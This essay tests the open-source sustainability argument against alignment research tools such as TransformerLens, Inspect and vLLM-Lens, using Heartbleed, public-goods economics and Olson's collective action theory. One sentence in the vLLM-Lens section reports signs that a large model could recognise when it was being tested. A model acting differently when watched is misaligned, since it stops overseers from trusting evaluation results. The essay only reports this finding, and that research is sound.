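# Where the open-source sustainability analogy breaks down for alignment research infrastructure

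## Alignment research tools and the open-source comparison

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Alignment research infrastructure is the shared software, hosted services, test collections and trained artefacts that alignment researchers build on. Much of it is free to use, but somebody still has to repair it, answer questions about it and adapt it to new models.

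Software developers have worried about the upkeep of shared tools for longer than alignment researchers have. Open-source software is software that anyone may run, read, change and pass on. Researchers who work on open-source sustainability study whether free software projects can keep getting the labour and money they need for upkeep. Their best-known finding is that companies worth billions rely on code that a few tired volunteers maintain. They conclude that shared tools get less upkeep than the benefit to users would justify, and they propose collecting money or labour from those users. It is easy, perhaps too easy, to apply both ideas to alignment tools. Testing whether they apply requires setting out the full argument, including its assumptions, and examining the evidence that made it persuasive for ordinary software.

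### The tools and the people who keep them

An interpretability library is software for reading and changing a model's internal computations. A well-known example is TransformerLens, whose current lead maintainer took over in February 2026. An evaluation framework, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, is software for running tests on models and recording the results. A test collection contains the tests themselves, and the institute also distributes one with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

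Alignment research infrastructure includes hosted services, trained artefacts and computing environments as well as code. A hosted service runs on somebody else's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers remote access to the internals of very large models, and the anonymous guide *Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends it for models with at least 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A trained artefact is the product of a training run that other people can reuse without repeating the run. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on its Gemma 2 models and put them online in 2024. These small networks break a model's internal activity into parts a person can hope to interpret. Large evaluations also need a computing environment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists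 a place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and the computers that host the models.

In software, a maintainer is someone who reviews changes, fixes faults and decides what goes into a project. Some projects appoint maintainers formally, while in others the job falls to whoever is already doing most of the work. A dependent is a project that needs other software to run. Dependents can have dependents of their own, so a hospital may rely on a library that its staff have never heard of and whose maintainer has no way of knowing that the hospital uses it.

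### Public goods and free riders

Economists call a good public if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can keep non-payers from using it. A street light is public in this sense, since a neighbour who didn't pay for it can still walk home in its light. Software meets the first condition because copying it takes nothing from the original. Whether it meets the second is a choice, since a company can exclude non-payers with licences and passwords, while open-source developers deliberately give up that power. Julian Reiss points out in *Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that law and technology determine who can exclude whom, so a good may be public at one time and not at another. Radio broadcasts, for example, were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology ended that.

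Free riding is using a shared good without contributing to its cost. Reiss gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Together they value it at 200, so building it makes sense, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays the whole 150, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whether Sally pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against a loss of 50). The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they get no station, though both would have preferred to share one.

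The condition for the good to be worth providing extends to any number of people. Write r for the most that each would give up to have it, and c for its cost. The good is worth providing when

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ > c

The left side is a sum, so a public good is worth providing if everyone's benefits together exceed its cost, even if no single person's do. A private good, such as a loaf of bread, needs a single buyer who values it above its cost.

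In the example, nothing gets built. Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes this outcome from one in which some members of the group produce the good, but inefficiently, because the rest leave them to it. Open source mostly belongs to the second type. The software exists, often because a programmer needed it and wrote it, but too little of the later work gets done. That work is duller and mainly benefits other people.

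### Heartbleed and *Roads and Bridges*

OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, made this problem famous. A group of security experts in Britain began it in 1998, working from an Australian project called SSLeay, and by 2014 two-thirds of web servers used it to protect passwords and card numbers in transit. Nadia Eghbal describes its staffing and funding in *Roads and Bridges* (2016), a report for the Ford Foundation. One man, Stephen Henson, worked on OpenSSL full time. Steve Marquess, a security consultant to the US Department of Defense who joined in the early 2000s, was shocked to learn that Henson earned a fifth of what he did. Marquess set up a foundation to bring in consulting contracts, but its annual revenue never exceeded $1 million, and much of that went on security testing and servers. Donations never passed $2,000 a year. The whole team consisted of 11 developers, who volunteered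 much of their time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*.

In April 2014 Neel Mehta, an engineer at Google, found a serious flaw in the code. An engineer at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same one two days later. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, had been introduced in a 2011 update and gone unnoticed since. A skilled attacker could use it to capture passwords and card details from affected servers, including those behind Gmail, Instagram and Netflix. Marquess wrote that the real mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often".

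Marquess also responded to people who had trusted OpenSSL because its code was open. Programmers have an old saying that with enough eyes on the code, somebody will spot every bug. He told Communications of the ACM that the important part was "enough eyes", because visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

About 200 individuals then donated roughly $9,000 in the first round, which would not have paid one programmer for long. Companies gave more. The Chinese phone maker Smartisan gave $160,000, and the Linux Foundation, a trade association with corporate members, set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative with pledges of almost $4 million. (Eghbal counts thirteen companies behind it, while OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* lists nineteen.) By March 2015 OpenSSL had four full-time people, Marquess told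 KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Two were on three-year Linux Foundation fellowships, and the project paid the other two from donations and its own earnings. Marquess had asked for at least six. He was still worried because the team had stopped taking consulting work and its old clients had left. If the grants ran out, OpenSSL could end up poorer than before Heartbleed.

Heartbleed is strong evidence that a project can be indispensable and still have almost no money. It is weaker evidence that the lack of money caused the flaw, since rich companies also ship serious bugs and miss them for years. It does show that a critical piece of code was getting very little review, and that users who could easily have paid for more had not noticed.

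Eghbal explains the neglect as a free-rider problem. Everyone from lone programmers to the largest companies uses the code, and each user can assume that someone else will support it. She adds causes that the example of Bob and Sally leaves out. Many people, including some at software companies, believe that open source is already well funded. Marquess believed this about OpenSSL until he asked Henson how he supported himself. Hardly anyone outside programming knows about the problem, and a volunteer culture among programmers makes money awkward to bring up.

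She also reviewed the ways people had tried to raise funds, and the small ones raised little. Gratipay, a site for tipping programmers, spread $1,000 a week over 122 teams, which is less than $40 a month each. Crowdfunding did better for single features. Andrew Godwin raised £17,952 on Kickstarter for database work on Django, a framework for building websites, but a campaign like that pays for a finite project rather than ongoing maintenance. Sometimes a company hires a maintainer, but the job lasts only as long as the company's priorities stay the same. Engine Yard employed the maintainers of several tools for the Ruby programming language, and when it cut back, those tools lost their full-time maintainers at almost the same time. Pools with many corporate members raised far more, at least for the biggest projects. The Linux Foundation raised $30 million a year from firms such as IBM, Intel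 and Samsung, at a time when the foundation behind Django was taking in under $60,000 in donations.

Eghbal wants companies to give more money, but she argues that money alone will not fix a struggling project, because open source depends on people's time. Projects also need reviewers, documentation writers and new contributors, and their maintainers need to be able to plan three to five years ahead instead of six months. She rejects a general return to paid licences because free access made the software so useful. She also admits that nobody had a reliable count of who used which project, so knowledge of where the need was greatest remained "mostly anecdotal".

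### How much the software is worth

Eight years later, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to quantify the benefit in a Harvard Business School working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). *Public property as an economic factor* (Hoffmann, 2025) explains why this is difficult. Economists usually value a product at its price times the quantity sold, but open-source software has a price of zero, and nobody records the quantity because users don't have to report their use. Earlier researchers had worked around this for web servers, which are visible from outside. One such estimate valued two popular free ones, Apache and nginx, at a combined $4.5 billion in the United States in 2018, but web servers are a small part of all open-source software.

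The three economists used the cost of writing the software again as its price. They estimated this cost with COCOMO II, a standard formula that converts an amount of code into programmers' labour, adjusting for the complexity of the task. To estimate the quantity, they combined the Census II, which records open-source code inside the products that companies sell, with data from a firm called BuiltWith, which records the code in companies' websites. The figures describe the end of 2020.

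What comes out depends heavily on who is supposed to do the rewriting.

| If the widely used packages did not exist and … | Estimate |
|---|---|
| programmers rewrote each package once, for everyone | $4.15 billion |
| every company rewrote every package it uses | $8.8 trillion |
| one firm rewrote each package and sold it to the rest | $177 million |

The study's headline figure comes from the middle row. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion brings the total to $12.2 trillion, roughly three and a half times what they spent.

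The bottom row is from an appendix, but Chad Whitacre thinks it should have been the main result. In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024), he argues that if free software vanished, companies would buy replacements from other firms rather than each write their own. On his reading of the appendix, total spending would then rise from $3.4 trillion to $3.400177 trillion, an increase too small to notice, which would refute the claim about three and a half times.

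Whitacre is surely right that nobody would write the same encryption library a hundred thousand times, so the $8.8 trillion doesn't forecast what companies would spend. But his preferred number also has a weakness, because what a seller could charge for something can be far less than it is worth to its users. A very thirsty person, for example, values a glass of water at much more than its normal price. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 50,000, so a reader who wants to know the size of the benefit needs to specify first which question they are asking.

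A more important limitation is that all three figures concern writing software, while the diagnosis is about maintaining it. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024), a survey of valuation methods, notes that estimates from lines of code leave out maintenance and all non-technical labour. Showing a shortfall would require knowing how much maintenance the packages get and how much their use would justify, and the study contains neither number. It indicates that the benefits are probably large, but the evidence of neglect is still mostly cases like OpenSSL.

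According to The Decoder's *Study*, a press account of the study, about 3,000 people, 5 percent of the developers, account for 96 percent of the value to users. Part of that concentration comes from a few highly valuable packages, and the rest comes from the same small group contributing to many projects. The estimate omits operating systems, so the true total is probably higher.

### The argument in five premises

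Alignment tools can look like small versions of OpenSSL. They are free, other people's work depends on them, and some of their maintainers have had to ask publicly for money, as in Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, which seeks a short grant to keep a project going until longer funding arrives. Reasoning from OpenSSL to these tools is an argument from analogy. In the form Paul Bartha gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, such an argument starts from known similarities between a source and a target and concludes that the target plausibly shares a further feature of the source. Here the source is ordinary open-source software, the target is alignment research infrastructure, and the further feature is a pair of claims, the diagnosis and the remedy.

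Testing the inference requires knowing which features of open source are supposed to cause the neglect and which are supposed to make it fixable. The features below are reconstructed from Eghbal's report and the economics of public goods, and an advocate might word them differently.

- P1: Sharing the tool costs almost nothing.
- P2: Many users, some of them rich, gain more from the tool than its upkeep costs.
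- P3: The tool stays useful long enough to be worth maintaining.
- P4: Anyone with the code can run the tool.
- P5: Anyone can inspect the tool and contribute to it.
- Diagnosis: The tool gets less upkeep than its users' benefit would justify.
- Remedy: Collecting money or labour from the users would correct this.

P1 means that supplying a copy of the software to the millionth user costs as little as supplying one to the second. Extra users still create work because they send in bug reports and requests, and Eghbal describes how growing demand wears maintainers down.

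P2 contains two claims. The first is the condition on public goods from above, that the combined benefits to all users exceed the cost. The second is that some of the users have money, which is plainly true of ordinary open source. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts the foundation's membership at roughly 1,500 companies. Rich users sometimes pay even where they could free ride. Max Langenkamp and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT interviewed 23 people about open-source software for machine learning and concluded that large companies support it because it helps them hire, gives them indirect control over the field's direction, and raises the value of what they already sell. A cloud provider, for example, gains when more people train models.

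P3 introduces time, because a week spent tidying code today is worthwhile only if people are still using that code next year. OpenSSL was sixteen years old when Heartbleed came to light, and most of the web still ran on it. Eghbal relies on this longevity in her closing appeal, where she stresses that the infrastructure already exists and its value is visible, so nobody is being asked to bet on an unproven idea.

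P4 is easy to miss because it is obviously true of most software. Someone who runs a website can download OpenSSL and install it on a machine they already have, and it works. Users therefore benefit from better code without anyone having to buy or obtain something else first.

P5 allows a company that depends on a library to support it with labour. The company can lend the library an engineer for a month, who can read all of the code and submit fixes. P5 is also why people hope that open code will be good code. However, P5 only means that people can inspect the code, and Heartbleed is a reminder that they may not.

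The diagnosis follows from these premises and the ordinary motives of free riders. Copies are free and the licence lets everyone have one (P1), so no user has to pay. The users' combined benefit is greater than the cost of upkeep (P2), they get it from the code alone (P4), and it lasts long enough to justify the work (P3). More upkeep would therefore be worth having, but each user has reason to leave it to the others. This is only a tendency. Henson worked on OpenSSL for years on a fifth of a consultant's salary, which no self-interested player in the radio-station example would have done.

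The remedy can work only if the diagnosis is correct and two further conditions hold. Users must have either money (the second half of P2) or usable labour (P5) to give, and the upkeep must be of a kind that money or labour from users can provide. P4 covers part of this last condition, because a better-kept codebase would not help users much if running the tool also required something they could not get. Eghbal's warning that money alone is not enough is relevant here too. A project whose only maintainer has no time to review other people's changes may not be able to make use of ten volunteers.

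### Which differences matter

Any two things differ in some respect, so a difference between web encryption and alignment tools doesn't by itself undermine the analogy. Counting similarities and differences doesn't help either, although textbooks recommend something like it, on the principle that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with flocking.

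Bartha's own proposal starts with the source. One sets out how the shared features are connected to the further feature there, then asks whether the target lacks anything critical to that connection. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that words such as "relevant" and "critical" remain ambiguous in his account. This is a fair objection to the general theory, but in a single case one can remove the ambiguity by writing the connection down. Given P1 to P5, a difference is relevant if it makes at least one of them false of the alignment tool in question. Alignment tools are newer than OpenSSL, and their developers have different reasons for writing them, but these differences are irrelevant unless somebody can say which premise they make false.

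If the premises lead to the conclusions for any shared tool, the argument doesn't need the comparison with open source. The open-source record still matters as evidence that the conclusions follow from the premises, because people have watched it happen there. But a critic could argue that the list of premises is wrong, and that OpenSSL lacked resources for some reason the five premises don't capture.

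Refuting a premise removes this argument for the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, a tool can go unmaintained because its only maintainer took another job, regardless of the economics of public goods.

It is most useful to distinguish differences that make the diagnosis wrong from those that only make the remedy unworkable. Suppose a library saves each of forty graduate students 50 hours a year, or 2,000 hours in all. Maintaining it properly would take 600 hours a year, but its one maintainer can spare only 200. The diagnosis applies here, since another 400 hours of work would preserve a much larger saving. If the students have no budgets and lack the specialist skill the repairs require, the remedy fails because they can contribute neither money nor useful labour. The diagnosis still applies, because the library is still worth 2,000 hours a year to them and still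 lacks 400 hours of maintenance. Someone outside the group might pay for those hours, but that would be a different remedy and would need its own argument.

In a further variation, the models that the library reads will go out of use in two months, and the 600 hours are a single overhaul without which the library will not run at all. Two months of use would save the students about 333 hours, which is less than the overhaul would take. P3 is therefore false, and the maintainer would be right to abandon the library even if a rich user offered to pay.

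## Small groups of specialist users

P2 is the premise that many users, some of them rich, gain more from a tool than its upkeep costs. This was clearly true of OpenSSL, because most of the web ran on it. It could be false for alignment tools because they have so few users. But having few users can also help, since an old argument in economics holds that small groups pay for shared goods more readily than large ones.

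### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the latest full count, puts technical AI safety research, a slightly wider field than alignment, at about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers make one). Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work for 67 active organisations, then made "an intuitive guess" for each. The author's figure for 2022 was 300. The fitted curve rises 21 percent a year, which would give about 730 in 2026 if growth has kept up.

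Any one tool serves only some alignment researchers. The interpretability category totals 122 full-time equivalents, 40 of them at Anthropic. This excludes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, because the whole company is classed under miscellaneous research. The evaluation category totals 100, half of them at the UK AI Security Institute.

These numbers are probably low, since they leave out people who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that some of the revision came from a change of method. The new version counts each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the past figures but not the current one, and this weakens the commenter's inference.

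Staff at the big companies are especially hard to count. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) suggests that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat, a website that discussed the column, reports its count as 373 people at four companies. Mentat also mentions roughly 200 at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the field analysis. The column covers "safety-oriented roles", a loose category that probably includes many people who would never use an interpretability library. The difference between 600 and 1,200 people in the field matters little here, because general scientific software has hundreds of times more users than either figure.

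### What each dependent would have to pay

In 2025 a commenter on the Manifund page for TransformerLens wrote that over 500 public code repositories relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. NumPy, which most scientific Python programs use for arrays of numbers, had nearly a thousand times as many in 2026, with 487,463 according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages.

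The gap between TransformerLens and NumPy is wider in downloads than in public dependents. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) lists 19,350 weekly downloads for TransformerLens in April 2026, or about 84,000 a month, compared with NumPy's 663 million. Neither measure counts people. One researcher may own ten repositories and have abandoned eight of them, automated tests download the same package repeatedly, and a company's private code doesn't appear among public dependents. TransformerLens also depends on NumPy, so people who install it usually install NumPy too.

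The size of the user base matters because most maintenance work doesn't grow with the number of users. Rewriting part of a library to work with a new model takes the same number of hours whether five people or five thousand want to use that model, although answering questions does take longer with more users.

Suppose a maintainer needs a stipend of $90,000 a year. Spread over 500 dependents, that is $180 each. Over 500,000 it is 18 cents.

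A thousandfold difference sounds fatal to the analogy, but $180 is a small sum beside the cost of employing a researcher. A better test is how much time the tool would have to save. Write F for the yearly cost of upkeep, w for the value of an hour of a user's time and n for the number of users. The upkeep pays for itself when each user saves, on average, more than

F / (w × n) hours a year

With F at $90,000 and w at $60, the users must save 1,500 hours in total. If the users are the 122 people at interpretability organisations, that is a little over 12 hours each. A library that spares them from writing their own code for every model could plausibly save that much time in its first week. With 500,000 users, each would need to save only 11 seconds.

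The first half of P2, that the combined benefit exceeds the cost, can easily hold for a popular interpretability library, but it is much less likely to hold for a less popular one. A tool with five users would have to save each of them 300 hours a year, close to two months of full-time work, to justify its maintenance. In ordinary open source, a widely used library has so many users that it is almost certainly worth maintaining, but for alignment tools somebody has to check case by case.

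### Fault reports, volunteers and successors

Users also find faults. Imagine that in any given year each user has one chance in a thousand of running into a particular fault, recognising it and reporting it. The chance that at least one of n users reports it within the year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 500 users, the maintainer has a 39 percent chance of receiving at least one report within a year and waits two years on average for the first. With 500,000 users, the average wait is less than a day.

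The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and specialists may well do better. Someone who studies a model's internals every day is more likely to notice a wrong number than a biology student who uses NumPy to average a column. If each user had a one in a hundred chance of reporting the fault within the year, there would be a 99 percent probability that at least one of 500 users would report it, so expertise could make up for most of the shortage of users. Expertise helps less with faults that shift a measurement slightly without causing a crash, because researchers studying something for the first time often have no right answer to compare their result with.

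Even the largest projects have few volunteers. According to Ecosyste.ms, 148 people filed bug reports or requests for NumPy in the year to June 2026, and 212 contributed code, or about one for every 2,300 dependents. At that rate, a library with 500 dependents would attract one code contributor every four or five years. The work on NumPy was also unevenly shared, with one contributor making nearly a third of the year's recorded changes.

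The share of users who contribute needn't be the same for every project. OpenSSL had only 11 developers, so a huge number of users doesn't guarantee many contributors. Most people who depended on it had never heard of it, whereas almost everyone who uses an interpretability library knows they are using it and can program.

Projects with few users have more trouble replacing a maintainer who leaves. If one user in a thousand has the skill and the wish to run the project, NumPy has hundreds of candidates and TransformerLens has perhaps one or none. Yet TransformerLens has changed leads at least twice. Neel Nanda created it and stepped back, and Bryce Meyer was running it in 2025, before the present lead took over. A small field can evidently find successors, at least for its best-known library. But it has fewer people to spare, because anyone able to take over could probably also do research,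 and research groups are looking for such people.

### Olson's argument for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave the strongest reason to think that small numbers help. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that small groups can often supply themselves with shared goods when large groups can't, because one member may value the good at more than its whole cost. Bob and Sally's failure to build a radio station is consistent with this argument. They were a group of only two, but neither of them valued the station that highly.

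Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost and s the share of the value that goes to one particular member. That member gains by paying for everything, even if nobody else contributes a cent, when

s × V > C, or equivalently s > C / V

Suppose good upkeep of a library is worth $300,000 a year to its users collectively and costs $90,000, so C / V is 0.3. A laboratory that gets 40 percent of the benefit gains $120,000, so it can pay the full $90,000 and still come out $30,000 ahead. The other users get the remaining $180,000 of benefit for free. If the same $300,000 were divided equally among 100 users, each would gain only $3,000, so none would pay the $90,000 and the library would not be well maintained.

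Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay the full cost of the good. This depends on how large a share of the benefit the largest member gets, and the number of members matters only because shares tend to shrink as the group grows. A field of 600 people could be privileged if a few laboratories do much of the work, but not if it consists of 600 students.

Olson also described groups in between, where no member would pay for everything but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute. Members can then bargain with or embarrass one another. Something a little like this happened on TransformerLens's Manifund page, where one user described how many projects relied on the library, and another thanked him for the comment and said he had just made a small donation.

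Alignment researchers supply tools they wanted for themselves. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* explains how Hughes and Perez speed up their own experiments, and they released two repositories of tools to the rest of the field. Nanda funded two months of work on TransformerLens in 2025 and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. He is an imperfect example of Olson's large member because he described that benefit as a side effect of helping the field, and nothing indicates that it exceeded his cost.

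The diagnosis can still be right where Olson's inequality holds, because the large member decides how much upkeep to buy and counts only its own benefit. Suppose the $90,000 for the same library is split into two half-time posts at $45,000 each. The first is worth $200,000 a year to all the users together, because it keeps the library running. The second is worth another $100,000, because it gets the documentation written and the smaller faults fixed.

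| | Cost | Worth to all users | Worth to the laboratory (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-time post | $45,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Second half-time post | $45,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |

The laboratory pays for the first post and stops, since the second would cost it $5,000 more than it got back. Without the second post, the users as a whole lose $55,000 a year. Olson concluded that a small group may get some of the good, but will usually get less than would be best for it. On his argument, alignment tools will exist and mostly run, but the work that mainly benefits other people will go undone. This is close to the diagnosis of open source.

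A small group can also waste effort by duplicating work. If three laboratories would each gain $120,000 from a tool that costs $90,000 to build, each may build a private version, and the field spends $270,000 when one shared copy could have served all three. None of the laboratories has underinvested in its own tool, but researchers outside the three still have nothing to use.

### Clubs and stadiums

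Four years after *Roads and Bridges*, Eghbal's *Working in Public* (2020) sorted open-source projects by how fast they gain users and how fast they gain contributors.

| | High user growth | Low user growth |
|---|---|---|
| High contributor growth | Federation | Club |
| Low contributor growth | Stadium | Toy |

A stadium project has a few people doing the work for a very large number of users, as OpenSSL did in 2014. A club has few users, but most of them contribute. A toy is typically a personal project.

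Asking users to contribute works best for stadiums, because when hundreds of thousands of people use a library and give nothing, even a tiny contribution from each would make a large difference. In a club, the users already do the work, so asking them to contribute would mostly mean asking the same people for more hours. An alignment tool that is a true club therefore has a smaller free-rider problem than OpenSSL had, and would gain less from solving it.

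A small project is a club, however, only if its users contribute. In 2025, TransformerLens had hundreds of dependents, but its funding request named just two people, Meyer and Fabian Degen, whom he was mentoring. Meyer also volunteered to answer users' questions on Slack. This looks more like a very small stadium. The open-source diagnosis still makes sense for such a project, though it has far fewer users who could fund it.

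Degen has since tried to bring in more contributors. In 2026 he opened a survey asking AI safety researchers which open-source tools or features they wished existed, including anything they kept having to rebuild for themselves. He planned to publish a list of wanted projects after the survey closed on 1 September. He thinks many students and young professionals want to enter the field but can't find a mentor, and that they could build something useful if experienced researchers told them what was needed. To the objection that newcomers won't build it well, he answers that he expects many of the requests to be for features in existing tools, where the maintainers can control quality. That is reasonable, but a project's only maintainer, if already overworked, has very little time to review newcomers' code.

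In an earlier survey, in March 2022, four researchers asked people in alignment how they worked and what tools would help, mainly with AI-powered tools in mind, and received 22 responses. Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing, writing and brainstorming, and many liked the idea of an AI version of their favourite researcher that could comment on drafts. Only some of them needed code libraries much, though one reported spending 70 to 75 percent of their interpretability time on coding and debugging. Language models have changed so much since then that the wish list is mainly of historical interest. The sample was tiny, but it equalled about 7 percent of the 300 full-time researchers estimated for that year, a far larger share of users than OpenSSL's developers could ever have surveyed.

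### Few users, many people affected

The number of users may be the wrong measure of a library's importance. METR and Apollo Research, whose main work is testing AI models, are among the organisations with repositories that depend on TransformerLens. If their results influence whether a company releases a model, or with what safeguards, a fault in a library with a few hundred users could affect a very large number of people who don't use it.

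This is a good reason not to rank tools by downloads. It also changes what the argument from open source can show. Suppose a library has 100 users who each gain $500 a year from good upkeep, or $50,000 in total, and the upkeep costs $90,000 a year. The users' benefit alone doesn't justify that cost, but the library is still worth maintaining if people outside the group gain more than $40,000 a year from the better decisions that result.

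But in that case the remedy fails even though the tool is worth funding, because users can't be expected to pay $90,000 for something worth $50,000 to them, however well somebody organises the collection. The diagnosis fails too, at least in the form borrowed from open source, because it compares upkeep with the *users'* benefit. That leaves the case for paying on behalf of the public, as governments do for much basic research. Ordinary software also has outside beneficiaries, such as the shoppers whose card numbers OpenSSL protected. But the shops and banks serving those shoppers used the library themselves, and they earned enough from the shoppers to pay for its upkeep many times over.

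The size of the outside benefit is also very hard to establish. In the example, if better upkeep has a one in a thousand chance each year of improving a decision about a model, that decision must be worth at least $40 million to outsiders to justify the funding. Some decisions about widely used models surely are. But the one in a thousand figure is a guess, and people could make a similar one for almost any tool, including tools nobody would miss. A funder who accepts the argument still has to find out which tools inform real decisions, which can't be learned by counting repositories.

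### AI agents as users

Some users of these libraries are now AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. An agent can install a library and run experiments with it. DepScope, the source of the download figure for TransformerLens, rates packages to help agents choose what to install and describes its service as "Package intelligence for AI agents". It gives TransformerLens 75 out of 100, with full marks for maintenance and none for community.

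Agents could make a tool much more valuable without adding anyone to the field. The library in the earlier example is worth $3,000 a year to each of 100 researchers. A laboratory that employs ten of them gains $30,000, far less than the $90,000 that upkeep costs. If agents let those ten do four times as much useful work with the library, the laboratory's benefit rises to $120,000, and it would now pay for the upkeep by itself. In Olson's terms, the agents have made the group privileged. But they haven't added any potential donors, because an agent has no budget apart from its operator's.

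AI agents may make up for a library's small number of users. An agent that hits a fault can write a clear report and propose a fix within minutes, so maintainers are more likely to learn about faults. Someone still has to decide whether each fix is right. If every agent sends one, a lone maintainer could have as much to review as a much larger project would, with no more help than before.

Agents could also shrink the user base. When writing code is slow, a shared library saves each group weeks. If an agent can write the needed parts in an afternoon, the library saves much less time, and some groups will stop using it. The shared library would still let many people check the same code, which may matter more than the time saved when the code measures a model's internals.

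## How fast the tools go out of date

Improvements made to OpenSSL's code in 2004 were still helping people in 2014, because web servers still needed the same sort of encryption. P3 is the premise that a tool stays useful long enough to be worth maintaining. This is a much bigger assumption for alignment tools, because researchers use them on models that developers replace every few months.

At least four things can make an alignment tool obsolete. Developers release models with new architectures, which existing libraries don't support, and larger models, which those libraries may run very slowly or not at all. Researchers abandon methods that disappoint them. Models also improve until they answer nearly every question on a test correctly, so the test no longer separates good models from better ones. (Developers withdraw old models too, but that is a problem of access more than of age.) A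 few weeks of work may be enough to add support for a new architecture, but no amount of work will help a tool for a method that nobody uses.

### New architectures

A library has to support a model's architecture, the design of its layers and connections, before researchers can use it to read the model's internals. New architectures come out often. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* lists two additions on 29 August 2026 alone, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Tencent's Hy4-preview.

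This problem has affected TransformerLens since 2022. After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda wrote the library because the free tools for independent researchers frustrated him. Its users attach hooks to points in a model's computation, where the library can copy the numbers passing through or replace them to see how the output changes.

Versions 1 and 2 rebuilt every model in order to do this. Most open-weight models are available from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and publishes Transformers, a library of code for running them. TransformerLens didn't run that code. It had its own implementation of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, with hooks built in at every step. When a user loaded a model, the library fetched the trained parameters and rearranged them to fit this implementation. To add a new architecture, a contributor had to

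1. work out how the design differed from those the library already had,
2. write the differences into the shared implementation,
3. write code to rearrange the new model's parameters, and
4. check that the rebuilt model gave the same outputs as Hugging Face's.

In return, an experiment written for one model would run on all the others. But a small mistake in rebuilding a model could go unnoticed, and a researcher would then be studying a slightly different model from the one the developer released.

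Support for new models fell behind. Bryce Meyer, who took over as maintainer in 2024, talked to about a dozen users that spring, and missing models were among their most common complaints. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many people who wanted to add a model didn't know how to begin, and that it was hard to make sure the outputs matched. He listed several possible fixes, including a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models, but thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer. He expected the problem to get much worse as the number of models grew.

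The project eventually chose a wrapper. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026 after more than a year of work, runs Hugging Face's own code with an adapter around it. The adapter identifies which parts of the Hugging Face model correspond to a small set of standard components, such as the embedding, which turns words into numbers, and attention, which moves information between words. The library then attaches hooks with the same names to the same components in every model. A contributor now writes one adapter for each architecture and leaves the model's own code unchanged.

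At the release of version 2.0, TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 started with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, or nearly 190 models per architecture, since many models share a design. (The project may not count families and architectures in quite the same way.)

Most users had little to change. A typical notebook needed a new line to import the library and another to load the model, and the old hook names still worked. However, earlier versions simplified a model's parameters while loading it, for instance by merging the scaling in its normalisation steps into neighbouring layers. This leaves the model's predictions the same but changes its internal values. Version 3.0 keeps the published parameters unless the user asks for the old treatment, which TransformerLens calls the biggest change in behaviour. Someone who edits only the two lines could therefore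 get different internal measurements without seeing an error message.

Adapters need upkeep as well. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* includes a patch for a fault in Hugging Face's library, with a note that the patch can be removed once Hugging Face fixes the fault. The project also still works best on transformers. It can read Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention, but its main checking suite doesn't cover them because it is designed for a transformer's parts.

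New architectures have made TransformerLens hard to maintain, but four years after its creation it works with more models than ever, so P3 has held for it so far. Keeping it useful took one very large overhaul.

### Larger models

A library can support a model but run it too slowly to be useful. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens, a small add-on to vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models quickly. Its developers wanted to study the largest of these models because researchers had found some behaviour that matters for safety only there, including signs that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 could recognise when somebody was testing it. Existing tools either didn't support models of that size or ran them too slowly.

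The developers compared how fast each tool could generate 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, while recording the model's internal activity at a single layer for every piece of text. The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

| Tool | Time taken, compared with vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times as long |
| nnsight (version 0.6.3, running on vLLM) | 10.6 times as long |
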